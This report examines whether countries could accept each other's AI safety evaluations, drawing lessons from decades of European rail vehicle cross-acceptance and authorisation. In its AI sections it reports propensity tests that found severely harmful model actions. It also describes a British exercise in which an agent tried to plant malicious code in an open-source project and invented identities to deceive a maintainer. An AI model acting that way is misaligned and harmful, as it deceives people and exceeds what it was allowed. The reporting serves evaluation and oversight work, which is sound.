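# Can AI safety evaluations be mutually recognised across countries? Lessons from European rail

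## What it means to recognise another country's safety assessment

Under mutual recognition, authorities in different countries accept each other's test results, assessors or approvals instead of repeating the work. For a long time each country did its own safety checks on products before people could use them, but governments now use mutual recognition for chemicals, cars, radio equipment and trains. It became a practical question for artificial intelligence in 2026, because several governments wanted to examine the same few models and some governments could not get access.

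The American company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding serious software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was able to examine it, but according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, EU authorities were not. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned something about how the model worked from talks with Anthropic but could not test it. The EU got access months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

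Suppose a British test report on a general-purpose AI model reaches the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of such models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The Office could rely on the British result or insist on its own test. Which is sensible depends largely on what "relying" would mean.

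### Four things an authority can accept

Accepting another country's test data, meaning the record of what the testers did and found, requires the least trust. The maker of a garden weedkiller can have one laboratory do a toxicity study under the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, and authorities in the other participating countries will accept the data. Each authority still decides for itself whether gardeners may buy the product. It only has to trust that the laboratory ran the study as described and recorded the results honestly. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the transcripts and scores of the test runs, with the prompts and settings that produced them.

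An assessor's report adds a judgement to the data. When a laboratory tests an electric kettle under the CB scheme, an international scheme for electrical goods, it reports whether the kettle meets the standard. Certifiers in other countries can then use that report to issue their own safety marks, after checking a few national differences such as mains voltage. They are trusting both the evidence and the assessor's interpretation of it, including the decision that there had been enough testing. That decision is far from routine in AI. Martino Lena includes when to stop testing and what makes an evaluation conclusive among the choices that shape a model's safety profile and that developers do not have to disclose.

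A country that recognises a foreign assessor's competence agrees in advance to accept the reports that assessor will write. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, American bodies designated by their own government can certify a Wi-Fi router against the EU's radio requirements. European authorities rely on the US government to choose capable bodies and drop those that perform poorly, rather than redoing each assessment themselves.

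A country that accepts another's final approval lets that country make the decision. Once one EU country has granted type-approval to a new model of car, dealers may sell it in all the others. The receiving countries accept the first country's data, its assessors and its view of how much risk is tolerable, so if the first country was lax, unsafe cars could end up on roads across the EU. The order of these steps is a rule of thumb, since an authority may trust a laboratory for years and still want to see its raw data each time, but each step leaves the second authority with less to decide.

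Britain and the EU have no approval of this kind to exchange for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time or those close to them. The AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, so a British test produces findings but no licence. The EU's AI Office can step in to enforce rules, but it does not license models for sale. The two sides could still accept each other's measurements of risk. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) includes aligning their methods to make this possible among its options. Each side would remain free to decide how much risk is too much.

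### Recognition and harmonisation

Harmonisation replaces different national requirements with common ones. Recognition can leave the requirements different and change only who has to do the checking, so it is possible with almost no harmonisation. In 1979, when Europe had no common rule on the strength of liqueur, the European Court of Justice ruled that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur, lawfully on sale in France, merely because it was weaker than German law required.

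The strength of a liqueur mattered little, however, and even in that case the court let countries refuse goods for reasons such as public health. When a product could do serious harm, an authority will want to know that the other country assessed roughly the same thing before accepting its result. So recognition usually requires some harmonisation first, at least of what to measure and how to record it.

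*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that jurisdictions emphasise different things, such as capability thresholds, access controls and human oversight, and that the lack of standard evaluation methods makes the resulting evidence hard to verify or reproduce. If British testers measure a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, but the EU AI Office wants to know how risky the model is in the form customers receive, the British result can be sound and still not give the Office the information it needs.

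Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, similarly distinguish aligning the provisions of policies from aligning what institutions do. In their account, close alignment of institutions can allow mutual recognition, as a supplement to aligned policies. This may not require a treaty. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), if government institutes agreed on the steps for evaluating a risk and then put those steps into their domestic rules, the steps would be a standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. Howell and Ifayemi also warn against aligning documentation on the lowest common denominator. The danger is at least as great for tests, since the easiest test to agree on may be one that every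 model passes.

### Conformity assessment and accreditation

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or system meets stated requirements. The manufacturer, the buyer or an independent body can do it. The manufacturer's own declaration is often enough for low-risk goods, but the law usually requires an independent body for products such as lifts or heart valves.

Someone must then check the outside assessor. Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that an assessor is competent for a given kind of work. The accreditation body examines the assessor's staff, methods, equipment and independence, and re-examines them at intervals. Accreditation covers only specified work, so a laboratory accredited to test kettles can't rely on that accreditation to test pressure vessels. National accreditation bodies also examine one another, under the international IAF and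 ILAC arrangements, so that an authority abroad can trust a laboratory it has never visited.

That network already exists, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades AI governance arrangements, lists a national accreditation body's signature of an IAF or ILAC arrangement as a criterion for capacity in cross-border recognition and enforcement. This is a weak indicator, because the signature shows only that the body works properly in general. It does not show that the body can judge a team testing frontier models, since someone must first write down what competence in such testing consists of. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute would help set the requirements for sensitive uses in Britain, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that meet them.

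Conformity assessment also depends on a stated requirement. A kettle, for example, passes or fails against a set standard. Many AI evaluations produce a measurement with no pass mark, so a regulator who accepts the measurement still has to decide what result is good enough.

### What AI safety evaluations test, and who runs them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test used as evidence about the risks of an AI model or system. It examines what the model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. There are four main kinds.

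Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. Testers set tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and use good prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out the model's strongest performance, a process called elicitation. The AI Security Institute used cyber capability tests to compare models with openly downloadable weights against closed ones. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

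Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran simulations of this kind and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs for Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for the earlier Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. A regulator abroad could accept the percentages as an honest record and still not know what they imply for users.

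In safeguard tests, testers try to get past a model's protections, either by talking the model out of its refusals or by slipping a request past the filters around it. Human-uplift tests measure how much a model helps a person do a task. Typically, one group of volunteers attempts the task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary resources such as web search, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' results. These trials are slow and expensive. Their results also depend on who the volunteers were, which makes them harder to apply in another country than scores on a fixed set of coding tasks.

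Developers run all four kinds on their own models. Governments have joined them since 2023, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar testing body. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department and has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The remaining evaluators are private, such as Apollo Research. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence it should expect of outside evaluators, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

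### Accepting a foreign test or repeating it

The obvious argument for recognition is that it would spare companies duplicated work and expense. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that companies will not want to give access in many different tailored ways, supply the same information repeatedly, or undergo several rounds of evaluation that yield the same evidence. The burden is probably heaviest for small firms. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that are unsure which rules to follow and even which firms to hire to check their compliance.

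Delay is a weaker argument for mutual recognition, at least for now. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that developers had delayed or withheld from the EU and UK in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier than regulation. Duplicate testing, most of it voluntary, does not seem to be delaying many releases. Authorities have faced delays, though. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026).

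Expertise is scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is not a large organisation, yet it is now testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). If ten such bodies each repeat the same work, their staff will have to leave other work undone.

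Each additional test site also adds a place from which a dangerous model could leak, a concern that reporters have already raised with the Commission. The test itself can go wrong too. In one British exercise, with internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but repeating such a test creates the same risk again.

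The argument against recognition is that it makes a country less independent. CEPS wants an AI Office that can evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house, without relying on developers' own attestations. Relying on another government also has risks, as Britain found in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released the model to approved partners that month without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, which the company had never before left out of pre-release testing. It then emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US had reviewed them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got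 the models. The institute regained access after 17 days.

That episode can be used to argue for or against recognition. Under a recognition agreement, Britain might have been able to use American results while it had no model. But the American review focused on American systems, and a British authority relying on it would have adopted the same priorities.

Local conditions are a second reason to test again. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, so *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends a balance between standard tests and tests fitted to local languages, cultures and uses. This justifies adding local tests more than repeating the whole assessment.

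The second tester may also catch what the first one missed. Anthropic changed some of its defences after British and American government researchers probed them. The British exercise that went wrong recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. This shows how much outside testers can find, but it does not prove that a second government's test found something new. Ticong reports that US officials had also reviewed Mythos 5, and they may have seen the same behaviour. Two governments can also test together, as the British and American institutes did in the AI Security Institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Both governments then get first-hand evidence from a single exercise, though both have to provide staff.

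European rail is a useful comparison because countries there started by separately approving the same trains and spent decades working out what they could accept from one another. They still argue over national rules. Rail also started with advantages that AI lacks. Engineers already knew how to measure a train's braking distance, and the EU had a common legislature and court to settle disputes. AI evaluators are still working out how to measure models that developers replace within months.

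## How European rail moved from national approvals to shared ones

European railways accepted each other's vehicles long before the EU existed. In the early 1920s they signed two agreements, known by their Italian initials as RIV, for goods wagons, and RIC, for passenger coaches. A wagon built to the agreed conditions carried the letters RIV on its side, and any member railway would take it over at the border and haul it onwards. Inspectors looked for damage and badly secured loads but did not re-examine the design. The railways were accepting each other's final approvals, which is the kind of recognition that requires the most trust.

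That trust was easier partly because governments had already agreed, at conferences in Bern in the 1880s, on a standard track gauge and basic dimensions for wheels and buffers. Each railway also lent wagons to its neighbours and borrowed theirs, so a railway that neglected maintenance could expect its neighbours to refuse its wagons. Frontier AI lacks this reciprocity because most of the models come from companies in the United States and China.

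RIC survives as a contract among many railways. UIC, the international railway association that hosts it, says that experts draft amendments, members vote on them, and the updated text takes effect each January. A related agreement lets members hand over a train without the usual technical examination. For wagons, a general contract between operators and wagon keepers replaced RIV in 2006.

### Why locomotives could not follow

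A wagon has to fit through the tunnels, roll on the rails and stop when the driver applies the air brake. A locomotive or self-propelled train also has to take power from the network and respond to its signals. IRG-Rail, the group of European rail regulators, notes that wagons and many coaches have been technically able to run across Europe for decades, while locomotives and self-propelled trains still face many constraints.

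Power is the most visible of these. Europe's main lines use four different electrical supplies: 25 kilovolts and 15 kilovolts of alternating current, and 3 and 1.5 kilovolts of direct current. A locomotive built for only one of them cannot continue onto a line that uses another. Signalling is harder, because each country developed its own equipment for warning the driver and stopping a train that passes a red light. A locomotive needs the matching receiver on board, and the currents it sends back through the rails must not disturb the circuits that detect trains. Braking also depends on the network. Engineers space signals according to how quickly they expect trains to stop, and some high-speed trains brake with magnets held just above the rail, which heat the track and can interfere with equipment beside it.

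*Mutual rolling stock cross-acceptance* (Mihm, 2011), a presentation from the EU's rail agency, describes the journey from London to Amsterdam. A train could make it in four hours, but would cross ten technical boundaries and need at least five authorisations. A locomotive's first authorisation cost between €5 million and €30 million, and each additional one cost about €2.5 million. Getting the German ICE approved in France and the French TGV approved in Germany took six years and cost €30 million.

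Some of this expense came from national rules rather than physical differences between networks. Mihm also complained that a locomotive might need a different fire extinguisher in each country, although any of them would put out a fire. Since the 1990s, much of the EU's work on rail has been to separate rules like this from requirements that reflect physical differences, such as voltage.

### Common specifications, 1996 to 2004

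The EU began by harmonising technical requirements. A 1996 directive covered high-speed lines, and a 2001 directive covered conventional lines on the main trans-European routes. Both provided for technical specifications for interoperability, which are binding EU-wide requirements, each covering one part of the rail system, such as wagons or signalling. A notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, would check new trains against these specifications.

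The specifications were slow to arrive. The Commission adopted the first ones for high-speed rail in 2002, six years after the directive, and those for conventional locomotives followed in 2011. They also applied only to new or upgraded equipment. The European Commission's *Full impact assessment* (2006) acknowledged that the network could therefore become uniform only as fast as railways paid to renew it, and that countries would need national rules to check foreign trains against old track long after the last specification was published.

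The specifications had gaps. On some subjects, called "open points", experts had not yet agreed a common requirement, so national rules applied. The specifications also had "specific cases", which were exceptions for one country's conditions. The European Commission (2006) said that it did not intend to force countries to accept each other's assessments of specific cases, since these assumed particular national conditions.

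The EU developed a single signalling system, the European Train Control System, to replace the national ones. But Mihm reported that each project had set its own requirements for on-board equipment, so one country had three incompatible versions on three routes. Authorising the equipment for a single network cost €2.5 million and took two years.

In 2004 an EU railway safety directive required every member state to have a national safety authority, separate from the railway companies, and set out how to treat older vehicles that crossed borders without any EU certificate. A companion regulation created the European Railway Agency, now the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), in Valenciennes, France. By 2011 it had about 150 staff and ran some 50 working parties with around 1,500 outside experts. The agency could draft specifications and bring the national authorities together, but it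 could not approve trains.

Member states also had to send the Commission lists of their national technical rules by the end of April 2005. Many missed the deadline, and the Commission's preliminary explanation was that the lists often didn't exist. The old state railways had approved locomotives on the judgement of experienced engineers, and their successors had trouble turning that judgement into written rules that an outsider could check. AI evaluators may face the same difficulty.

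The lists that did arrive were of limited use. Countries had to name their rules but not supply the contents, and some rules contained proprietary specifications. The rules also kept changing, so a manufacturer could face an entirely new requirement halfway through testing. Companies hardly ever contested these demands, and the Commission inferred that this was because a late train cost them more than an unjustified test.

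### Cross-acceptance between neighbours

By 2006 the European Commission regarded national locomotive approvals as one of the most serious barriers to new freight companies. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)784* (2006) pointed out that no member state could decide on its own that its authorisation would be valid in another. The alternative to waiting for full harmonisation was cross-acceptance. Under the Commission's definition, a vehicle authorised in one member state would still need authorisation in others, but their authorities would take account of all the checks the first authority had carried out.

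This aim was more modest than RIV's, since each country still made its own approval decision. The Commission thought mutual recognition could work for any characteristic of a train not directly linked to a particular network's infrastructure. The second country would then check only what was specific to its own network.

France and Germany had already tried something similar between themselves, first for high-speed trains and then for locomotives. The Commission took their experience as evidence that improvement was technically possible without excessive spending or demands on experts' time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because both countries were large, had big train manufacturers, and had an obvious interest in getting their trains into each other's markets. A small authority in a country without a train industry had less reason to make the effort.

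Operators and manufacturers liked cross-acceptance. In a brochure that the trade magazine Railway Pro quoted around 2010, their associations argued that it could deliver the results of harmonisation sooner than waiting for the specifications, though the national authorities would need time to develop enough trust. The companies that run the tracks were more doubtful, because they would have to pay if a badly designed vehicle damaged the network and had almost no way to recover the money. They also thought a common approval process might be worth at least as much as common rules.

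### Sorting national rules into groups A, B and C

The interoperability directive of 2008 merged the high-speed and conventional rail laws and set out a method for cross-acceptance. It limited what a second country's authority could check on a vehicle that was already authorised elsewhere, and it set deadlines for the authority's decision. If the authority missed the deadline, the law eventually treated the vehicle as authorised for that network.

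The method needed a common list of parameters, which are vehicle features that a country might have a rule about. The European Commission (2009) adopted the list, and the European Commission (2015) revised it to match newer specifications. The list includes national signalling equipment, brake discs and toilets. For every parameter, each country entered its rule and how to check it in a national reference document. The European Commission (2011) defined a rule to include testing requirements and approval procedures as well as technical limits, so a country that wanted a particular track test had to enter that too.

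Countries then went through one another's entries and put each rule into one of three groups:

- Group A was for international standards and for national rules that were equivalent for the purposes of safety. If one country had checked a train against a group A rule, the next had to accept the result.
- Group C was for rules that were strictly necessary because of the local infrastructure, such as the track gauge. The second country could insist on its own check.
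- Group B was for everything else, including rules that nobody had yet managed to compare. The second country could still check these, at least until somebody showed that they were equivalent.

The agency was responsible for compiling the results into one reference document. That document is now ERA's *Reference Document Database (RDD)*, which holds the national rules, and their equivalents, for authorising vehicles in the EU, Norway and Switzerland.

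The minimum diameter of a wheel, number 12.2.4.2 on the current list, shows how the sorting works. Many networks locate trains with axle counters, which are sensors on the rail that register each wheel as it passes. If a wheel is too small, the sensor may miss it, and the signalling could show a stretch of track as empty when there is a train on it. Suppose that country X has older sensors and requires wheels of at least 400 millimetres, even when fully worn. Three other countries have their own rules. (The countries and figures are invented.)

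| Country that has already approved the train | Its rule | Group, as X sees it | What X does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | At least 400 mm when fully worn | A | Accepts Y's check |
| Z | At least 400 mm when new | B | Can ask how small the wheel may become |
| W | At least 330 mm when fully worn, because its sensors are more sensitive | C | Checks the train against its own limit |

Z's rule sets the same number as X's, but the two aren't equivalent because Z measures at a different point in the wheel's life. The two countries could fix that by meeting and making a small change to the wording. X and W can't resolve their difference through discussion, because W's smaller wheels will be unsafe in X until X replaces its sensors. Anyone comparing AI evaluations will also have to distinguish differences in method, which the testers can remove, from differences in local conditions, which they can't.

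The result also depends on which country is accepting the other's rule. A train that meets X's rule at 400 millimetres will easily meet W's, so W can treat X's rule as equivalent even though X can't do the same for W's. Authorities therefore have to compare each pair of rules twice, once in each direction. Mihm listed 25 countries in 2011, which gives 600 judgements (25 × 24) for a single parameter if every country assesses every other country's rule.

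The authorities began by comparing rules with the neighbours that mattered to them. In 2011, 18 authorities were doing this in groups based on region or trade. One group consisted of Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France and Switzerland. A Nordic group included Germany, and another covered the countries along the freight corridor between the Netherlands and Italy. Some pairs of countries also had their own agreements. This was a sensible way to limit the work and focus it where trains crossed borders.

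It is hard to say how much the sorting achieved by itself. It could spare a manufacturer a repeated test, but the rules stayed in force and national authorities still decided on further authorisations. EIM, the track companies' association, was still discussing the groups eight years after the directive, in *Cross Acceptance Processes in the European Railway Network* (2016). By then, more than 14,000 national rules were in force.

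### The 2016 package and the agency as authoriser

One option the Commission examined in 2006 was to let the agency issue authorisations valid in several countries. The EU adopted it ten years later, in a package of rail laws. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), the agency authorises any vehicle whose area of use, meaning the networks on which it may run, covers more than one member state. If the vehicle will run in only one country, the applicant can choose between the agency and the national authority. National authorities still take part in the assessment for their own networks.

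The directive also set a new aim of reducing the number of national rules. Countries would still classify their rules to show which were equivalent, but they could keep a rule only on certain grounds, mainly a gap in the common specifications, a specific case, or the need to check that a vehicle was compatible with an existing network. They could also adopt urgent temporary rules, for example after an accident.

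The agency took up its new role in June 2019. According to Railway Technology, eight countries had switched by then: Bulgaria, Finland, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. The others could ask for another year, which was extended to the end of October 2020 because of the pandemic. The Commission opened proceedings against 13 member states for not reporting complete national legislation, and had closed 12 of the cases by May 2025.

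Applicants have used the new route. The agency handled around 1,800 authorisations in 2023, covering more than 21,000 vehicles, according to ERA (2024), and 83% of the authorisations it had handled since 2019 were for more than one country. By its own count, the agency approved 80,000 vehicles in its first five years as authoriser. Most of the 2023 authorisations were for wagons, which could already cross borders under RIV a century ago, so these totals are limited evidence about locomotives. The agency issued a little over a third of the EU's approvals of new vehicle types, the stage at which most of the technical examination happens.

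In 2023 the Commission amended the specifications so that the agency can authorise a suitable coach for the whole of Europe without involving the national authorities, provided no additional national rules apply. Something similar already existed for wagons. Wagons and coaches, which RIV and RIC had covered, were again the first vehicles to get a single approval, for much the same technical reasons.

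National authorities can still make agreements with each other under the directive, for instance to let a train run as far as a station just over the border. Few have done so officially. UNIFE (2026), the association of train manufacturers, complains that the existing agreements are hard to find. Many also save manufacturers little because, according to UNIFE, they still require full compliance with national rules and a certificate from a designated body, the assessor that checks a train against one country's rules.

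### How many national rules are left

At the start of 2016, when the agency and the member states began removing national rules, 14,312 of these rules applied to vehicle authorisation on top of the common specifications. By mid-2019 there were 1,026, according to ERA's *Evaluation Report* (2022). The decline then slowed sharply. The agency counted 821 in the EU, Norway and Switzerland in December 2023. In the EU's member states alone, the number fell from 13,459 in January 2016 to 796 in June 2024, according to the European Commission's *The progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025).

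The 94% fall in national rules overstates how much easier it became to approve trains. By 2015 the common specifications had grown to cover almost the whole network, which made thousands of national rules redundant, and countries began the clean-up by withdrawing these. They also had to remove entries that described one acceptable way of meeting a requirement, since these had never been binding. The agency also objected to national rules on subjects that the specifications had deliberately left out, such as brake discs, humidity and rain. The clean-up was worth doing because manufacturers could not tell from the old lists which rules still mattered, but it was easier than the work that remained.

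Many of the remaining rules are better justified. They cover things like old signalling systems and train detection, and some will last as long as the equipment does. The agency considers such rules useful during the transition because they stop a country's existing system from splitting into even more versions. Open points, however, can be closed if experts agree on a common requirement. The 2023 revision, for example, requires countries to give the agency the specifications of all train detection equipment on their tracks, which should help settle what a locomotive has to be compatible with.

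The count may still change for other reasons. In 2025 the Commission described the clean-up as "still in its infancy", because the agency had not finished assessing even the first set of rules from some countries. The count also treats every rule equally, whether it concerns a fire extinguisher or the system that stops a train at a red light.

The agency's director, Oana Gherghinescu, wrote in ERA (2026) that there had been real progress in aligning rules and authorising vehicles, but that "too often" interoperability "still stops at the border". ALLRAIL's *57th meeting of the Network of Representative Bodies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, told rail associations he agreed "100%" with greater harmonisation in place of 27 national approaches. He also promised to strengthen the agency within a year. Until then, anyone who builds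 a locomotive for several countries must find out which remaining rules apply on each network and show that the locomotive meets them.

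## How one train is approved for several countries

Suppose a manufacturer has designed an electric freight locomotive to haul trains from Germany through Austria to Italy. It has to run on 15 kilovolts of alternating current in the first two countries and 3 kilovolts of direct current in Italy, and it needs equipment for each country's signalling. Twenty years ago the manufacturer would have asked three authorities for three approvals. Now it sends one application to the EU's rail agency and, if all goes well, receives one authorisation for all three countries. (The locomotive and the figures for its brakes are fictional, but the procedure is real.)

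The national authorities still take part, as do several assessors hired by the manufacturer. Most of the work happens before anyone applies. ERA's *Guidelines for the practical arrangements for the vehicle authorisation process* (2024) divide the procedure into six stages, and the agency starts assessing the application only in the fifth.

### Preparing the application

The manufacturer first specifies the area of use, here the German, Austrian and Italian networks. Because this area covers more than one country, the application must go to the agency. The area of use also determines which national rules apply, and the authorisation is valid only within it.

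The manufacturer needs a type authorisation for the design and a separate authorisation for each locomotive before it goes on the market. The full examination happens only once, for the type. For every later locomotive, the manufacturer declares that it matches the approved design, and the agency has a month to decide. UNIFE, the manufacturers' association, wants to abolish the application for each later locomotive and rely on the declaration alone.

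Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018), the manufacturer must identify every requirement that applies, assign each one to a part of the locomotive or to a condition on its use, and show that the design meets it. Many requirements come from the common specifications or the three countries' national rules, but these don't cover every hazard, so the manufacturer must find the others through its own risk assessment. For example, if the equipment for two electrical supplies shares a cabinet, there may be no rule about what happens when one half overheats.

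The manufacturer can also ask the agency and the three national authorities for an early opinion on its plans. ERA's *Applications for Vehicle (type) Authorisations (VAs)* explains that this step is optional, but that the authorities cannot refuse a request. They have one month to check that the file is complete and two more to give their opinion, which records the versions of the common specifications and national rules that will apply. The manufacturer then has up to seven years to submit its application. The opinion gives some protection against rule changes during testing, but UNIFE notes that it does not fully freeze the requirements, and a change in the law can still invalidate it.

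The locomotive must also make test runs. A national authority issues a temporary permit for these if its country's law requires one. The companies that run the tracks set the conditions for the tests, and the regulation allows them little other role in the authorisation.

### Three kinds of assessor

A notified body checks the locomotive against the common specifications. It reviews the design, examines the results of tests on a finished locomotive, and issues certificates with a report explaining them. The requirements are the same throughout the EU, so the manufacturer needs this check only once, and a certificate from a German notified body is valid in Italy.

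A designated body checks the locomotive against one country's national rules, so the manufacturer needs a check for each of Germany, Austria and Italy. The body responsible for the Italian rules might check that the locomotive's electrical currents do not disturb the circuits that detect trains on Italian track. If two countries have classified their rules on a subject as equivalent, a check against one country's rules counts for the other.

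An assessment body checks whether the manufacturer's engineers looked for hazards systematically, dealt with the ones they found, and followed their own safety and quality procedures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the method the manufacturer must follow to manage risk. It also requires the assessment body to report its assessment plan, the scope and limitations of its work, any breaches of the regulation, and its conclusions.

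Under the regulation, an assessment body can be part of the company whose work it assesses, as long as it is independent and competent. It must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, and be either accredited or recognised by a national body. Recognition lasts no more than five years in most cases. If a company does not want its risk assessment recognised abroad, its assessor must still be competent, independent and impartial, but the national safety authority can agree to relax the other criteria.

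The manufacturer remains responsible for the locomotive. It signs a declaration that each main part meets the requirements, and another that it has controlled all the risks it identified to an acceptable level. It can disagree with the assessment body if it explains and documents why. If the locomotive fails to meet a requirement, the manufacturer can change the design or propose a restriction, such as a lower speed on certain track, which the relevant assessor then checks.

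| Who | What they check | Against which requirement | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Design and test results | Common EU specifications | Certificates and a report |
| Designated body | Features covered by national rules | One country's national rules | Certificate and a report |
| Assessment body | How the manufacturer managed risk | The EU regulation on risk assessment | Safety assessment report |
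| Manufacturer | The whole locomotive | All applicable law | Signed declarations |
| National safety authority | The parts of the file about national rules | Its own country's rules | Assessment with a positive or negative result |
| EU agency | The rest of the file, and whether the national results are consistent | Common specifications and other EU law | Authorisation for the area of use |

### From application to decision

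The manufacturer submits its file through the one-stop shop, an online portal that passes it to all three national authorities. The authorities and the agency must raise problems and record their conclusions there, so everyone works from the same file.

The manufacturer can apply in any official EU language, but each national authority can ask for translations of parts of the file. UNIFE complains that translating the detailed technical documents takes a massive effort, and wants every authority to accept English.

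The agency and the national authorities have one month to check that the file is complete. The agency must then decide within four months. If something is missing, the four months start when the manufacturer supplies it. These limits don't cover the time needed to design and test the locomotive or obtain the assessors' reports.

The agency and the national authorities must reach "reasonable assurance" that the manufacturer and its assessors have done their work properly, but they don't normally test the locomotive again. The agency checks, for example, that the manufacturer chose the right specifications, that the assessors were accredited for the work, and that the certificates cover the whole locomotive.

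If the manufacturer used the common EU method for its risk assessment, the agency mainly has to confirm that the manufacturer signed the declaration and that the assessment body's report supports it. If the manufacturer used another method for some requirements, the agency must examine the assessment itself, including whether the list of hazards is plausible and whether the manufacturer dealt with each one. This gives manufacturers a good reason to use the common method.

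The national authorities do similar checks, but the European Commission's regulation limits them to their own national rules. The Italian authority therefore can't reassess whether the locomotive's frame is strong enough if the common specifications already cover frame strength.

UNIFE points out that EU law asks authorities to check only that the file is complete, relevant and consistent. It says they often go further and question the certificates themselves, which leads to delays and duplicate charges. It wants authorities to accept the certificates without further checks, and the agency to monitor the assessors more closely instead. UNIFE's members pay for the repeated work, so they have an obvious interest in this argument, but the wording of the law gives them some support. However, "relevant" can cover a lot. If the assessor approved the brakes based on tests at 120 km/h and the locomotive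 can reach 160 km/h, an official who asks about this is both checking the relevance of the evidence and questioning the assessor's judgement.

The authorities record every problem in a shared log and give it one of four grades:

- Type 1 is a question that the manufacturer must answer so that the authority can understand the file.
- Type 2 is a minor point, and the manufacturer can decide what to do about it.
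- Type 3 requires a change to the file, but the agency can still authorise the locomotive with stricter conditions on its use.
- Type 4 prevents authorisation until the manufacturer resolves it.

An authority can ask for more information at any time, and the assessment normally continues while the manufacturer answers. If the authority has evidence of a problem serious enough to prevent authorisation, it can record a "justified doubt", which is always type 4, and must give its reasons. It can then check the file in more detail or ask for new tests on the track. It may describe the problem but not prescribe the solution. For example, if the Italian authority thinks the locomotive could disturb Italian track circuits, it can ask for new measurements but cannot insist on a particular filter. The manufacturer and the agency can agree to pause the assessment deadline during these extra checks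 or tests.

Before deciding, the agency compares the three national results. Suppose the German and Austrian authorities are satisfied but the Italian authority is not. If the agency disagrees with the Italian assessment, the two have a month to find a solution. If they fail, the Italian authority can take the case to the agency's Board of Appeal. Under the 2016 interoperability directive, if the board sides with the Italian authority, the agency authorises the locomotive for Germany and Austria but not for the Italian network.

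One slow authority can still delay the decision for all three countries, because the national authorities have no earlier deadline of their own for sending the agency their assessments. UNIFE wants to give them three weeks to check that the file is complete and three months to assess it. Railway companies also complain about cost. *Revision of the ERA Regulation* (2026), a position paper from their European association, CER, reports that the agency's fees and charges have "increased heavily" since the 2016 reforms.

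The authorisation states the area of use, any restrictions, and the specifications and national rules that the locomotive meets. The agency also enters the type in a public register. If the agency refuses the application or adds restrictions, the manufacturer has a month to ask for a review, and the agency has two months to respond. The manufacturer can't submit new evidence in the review, but it can appeal the outcome.

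If the manufacturer later finds a customer in Sweden, it can apply to extend the locomotive's area of use. The agency and the Swedish authority then check only whether the locomotive meets Sweden's national rules and is compatible with the Swedish network. The European Commission's regulation forbids them to repeat checks from the earlier authorisation.

### When another assessor must accept a report

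The same principle applies to risk assessments, including those for individual parts of a train. Suppose the manufacturer buys the locomotive's electronic brake unit from a supplier that has already sold it for use in France. For that earlier project, a French assessment body examined the supplier's risk management and wrote a positive report, and the project went ahead. The Austrian body now assessing the new locomotive must decide what to do with the French report.

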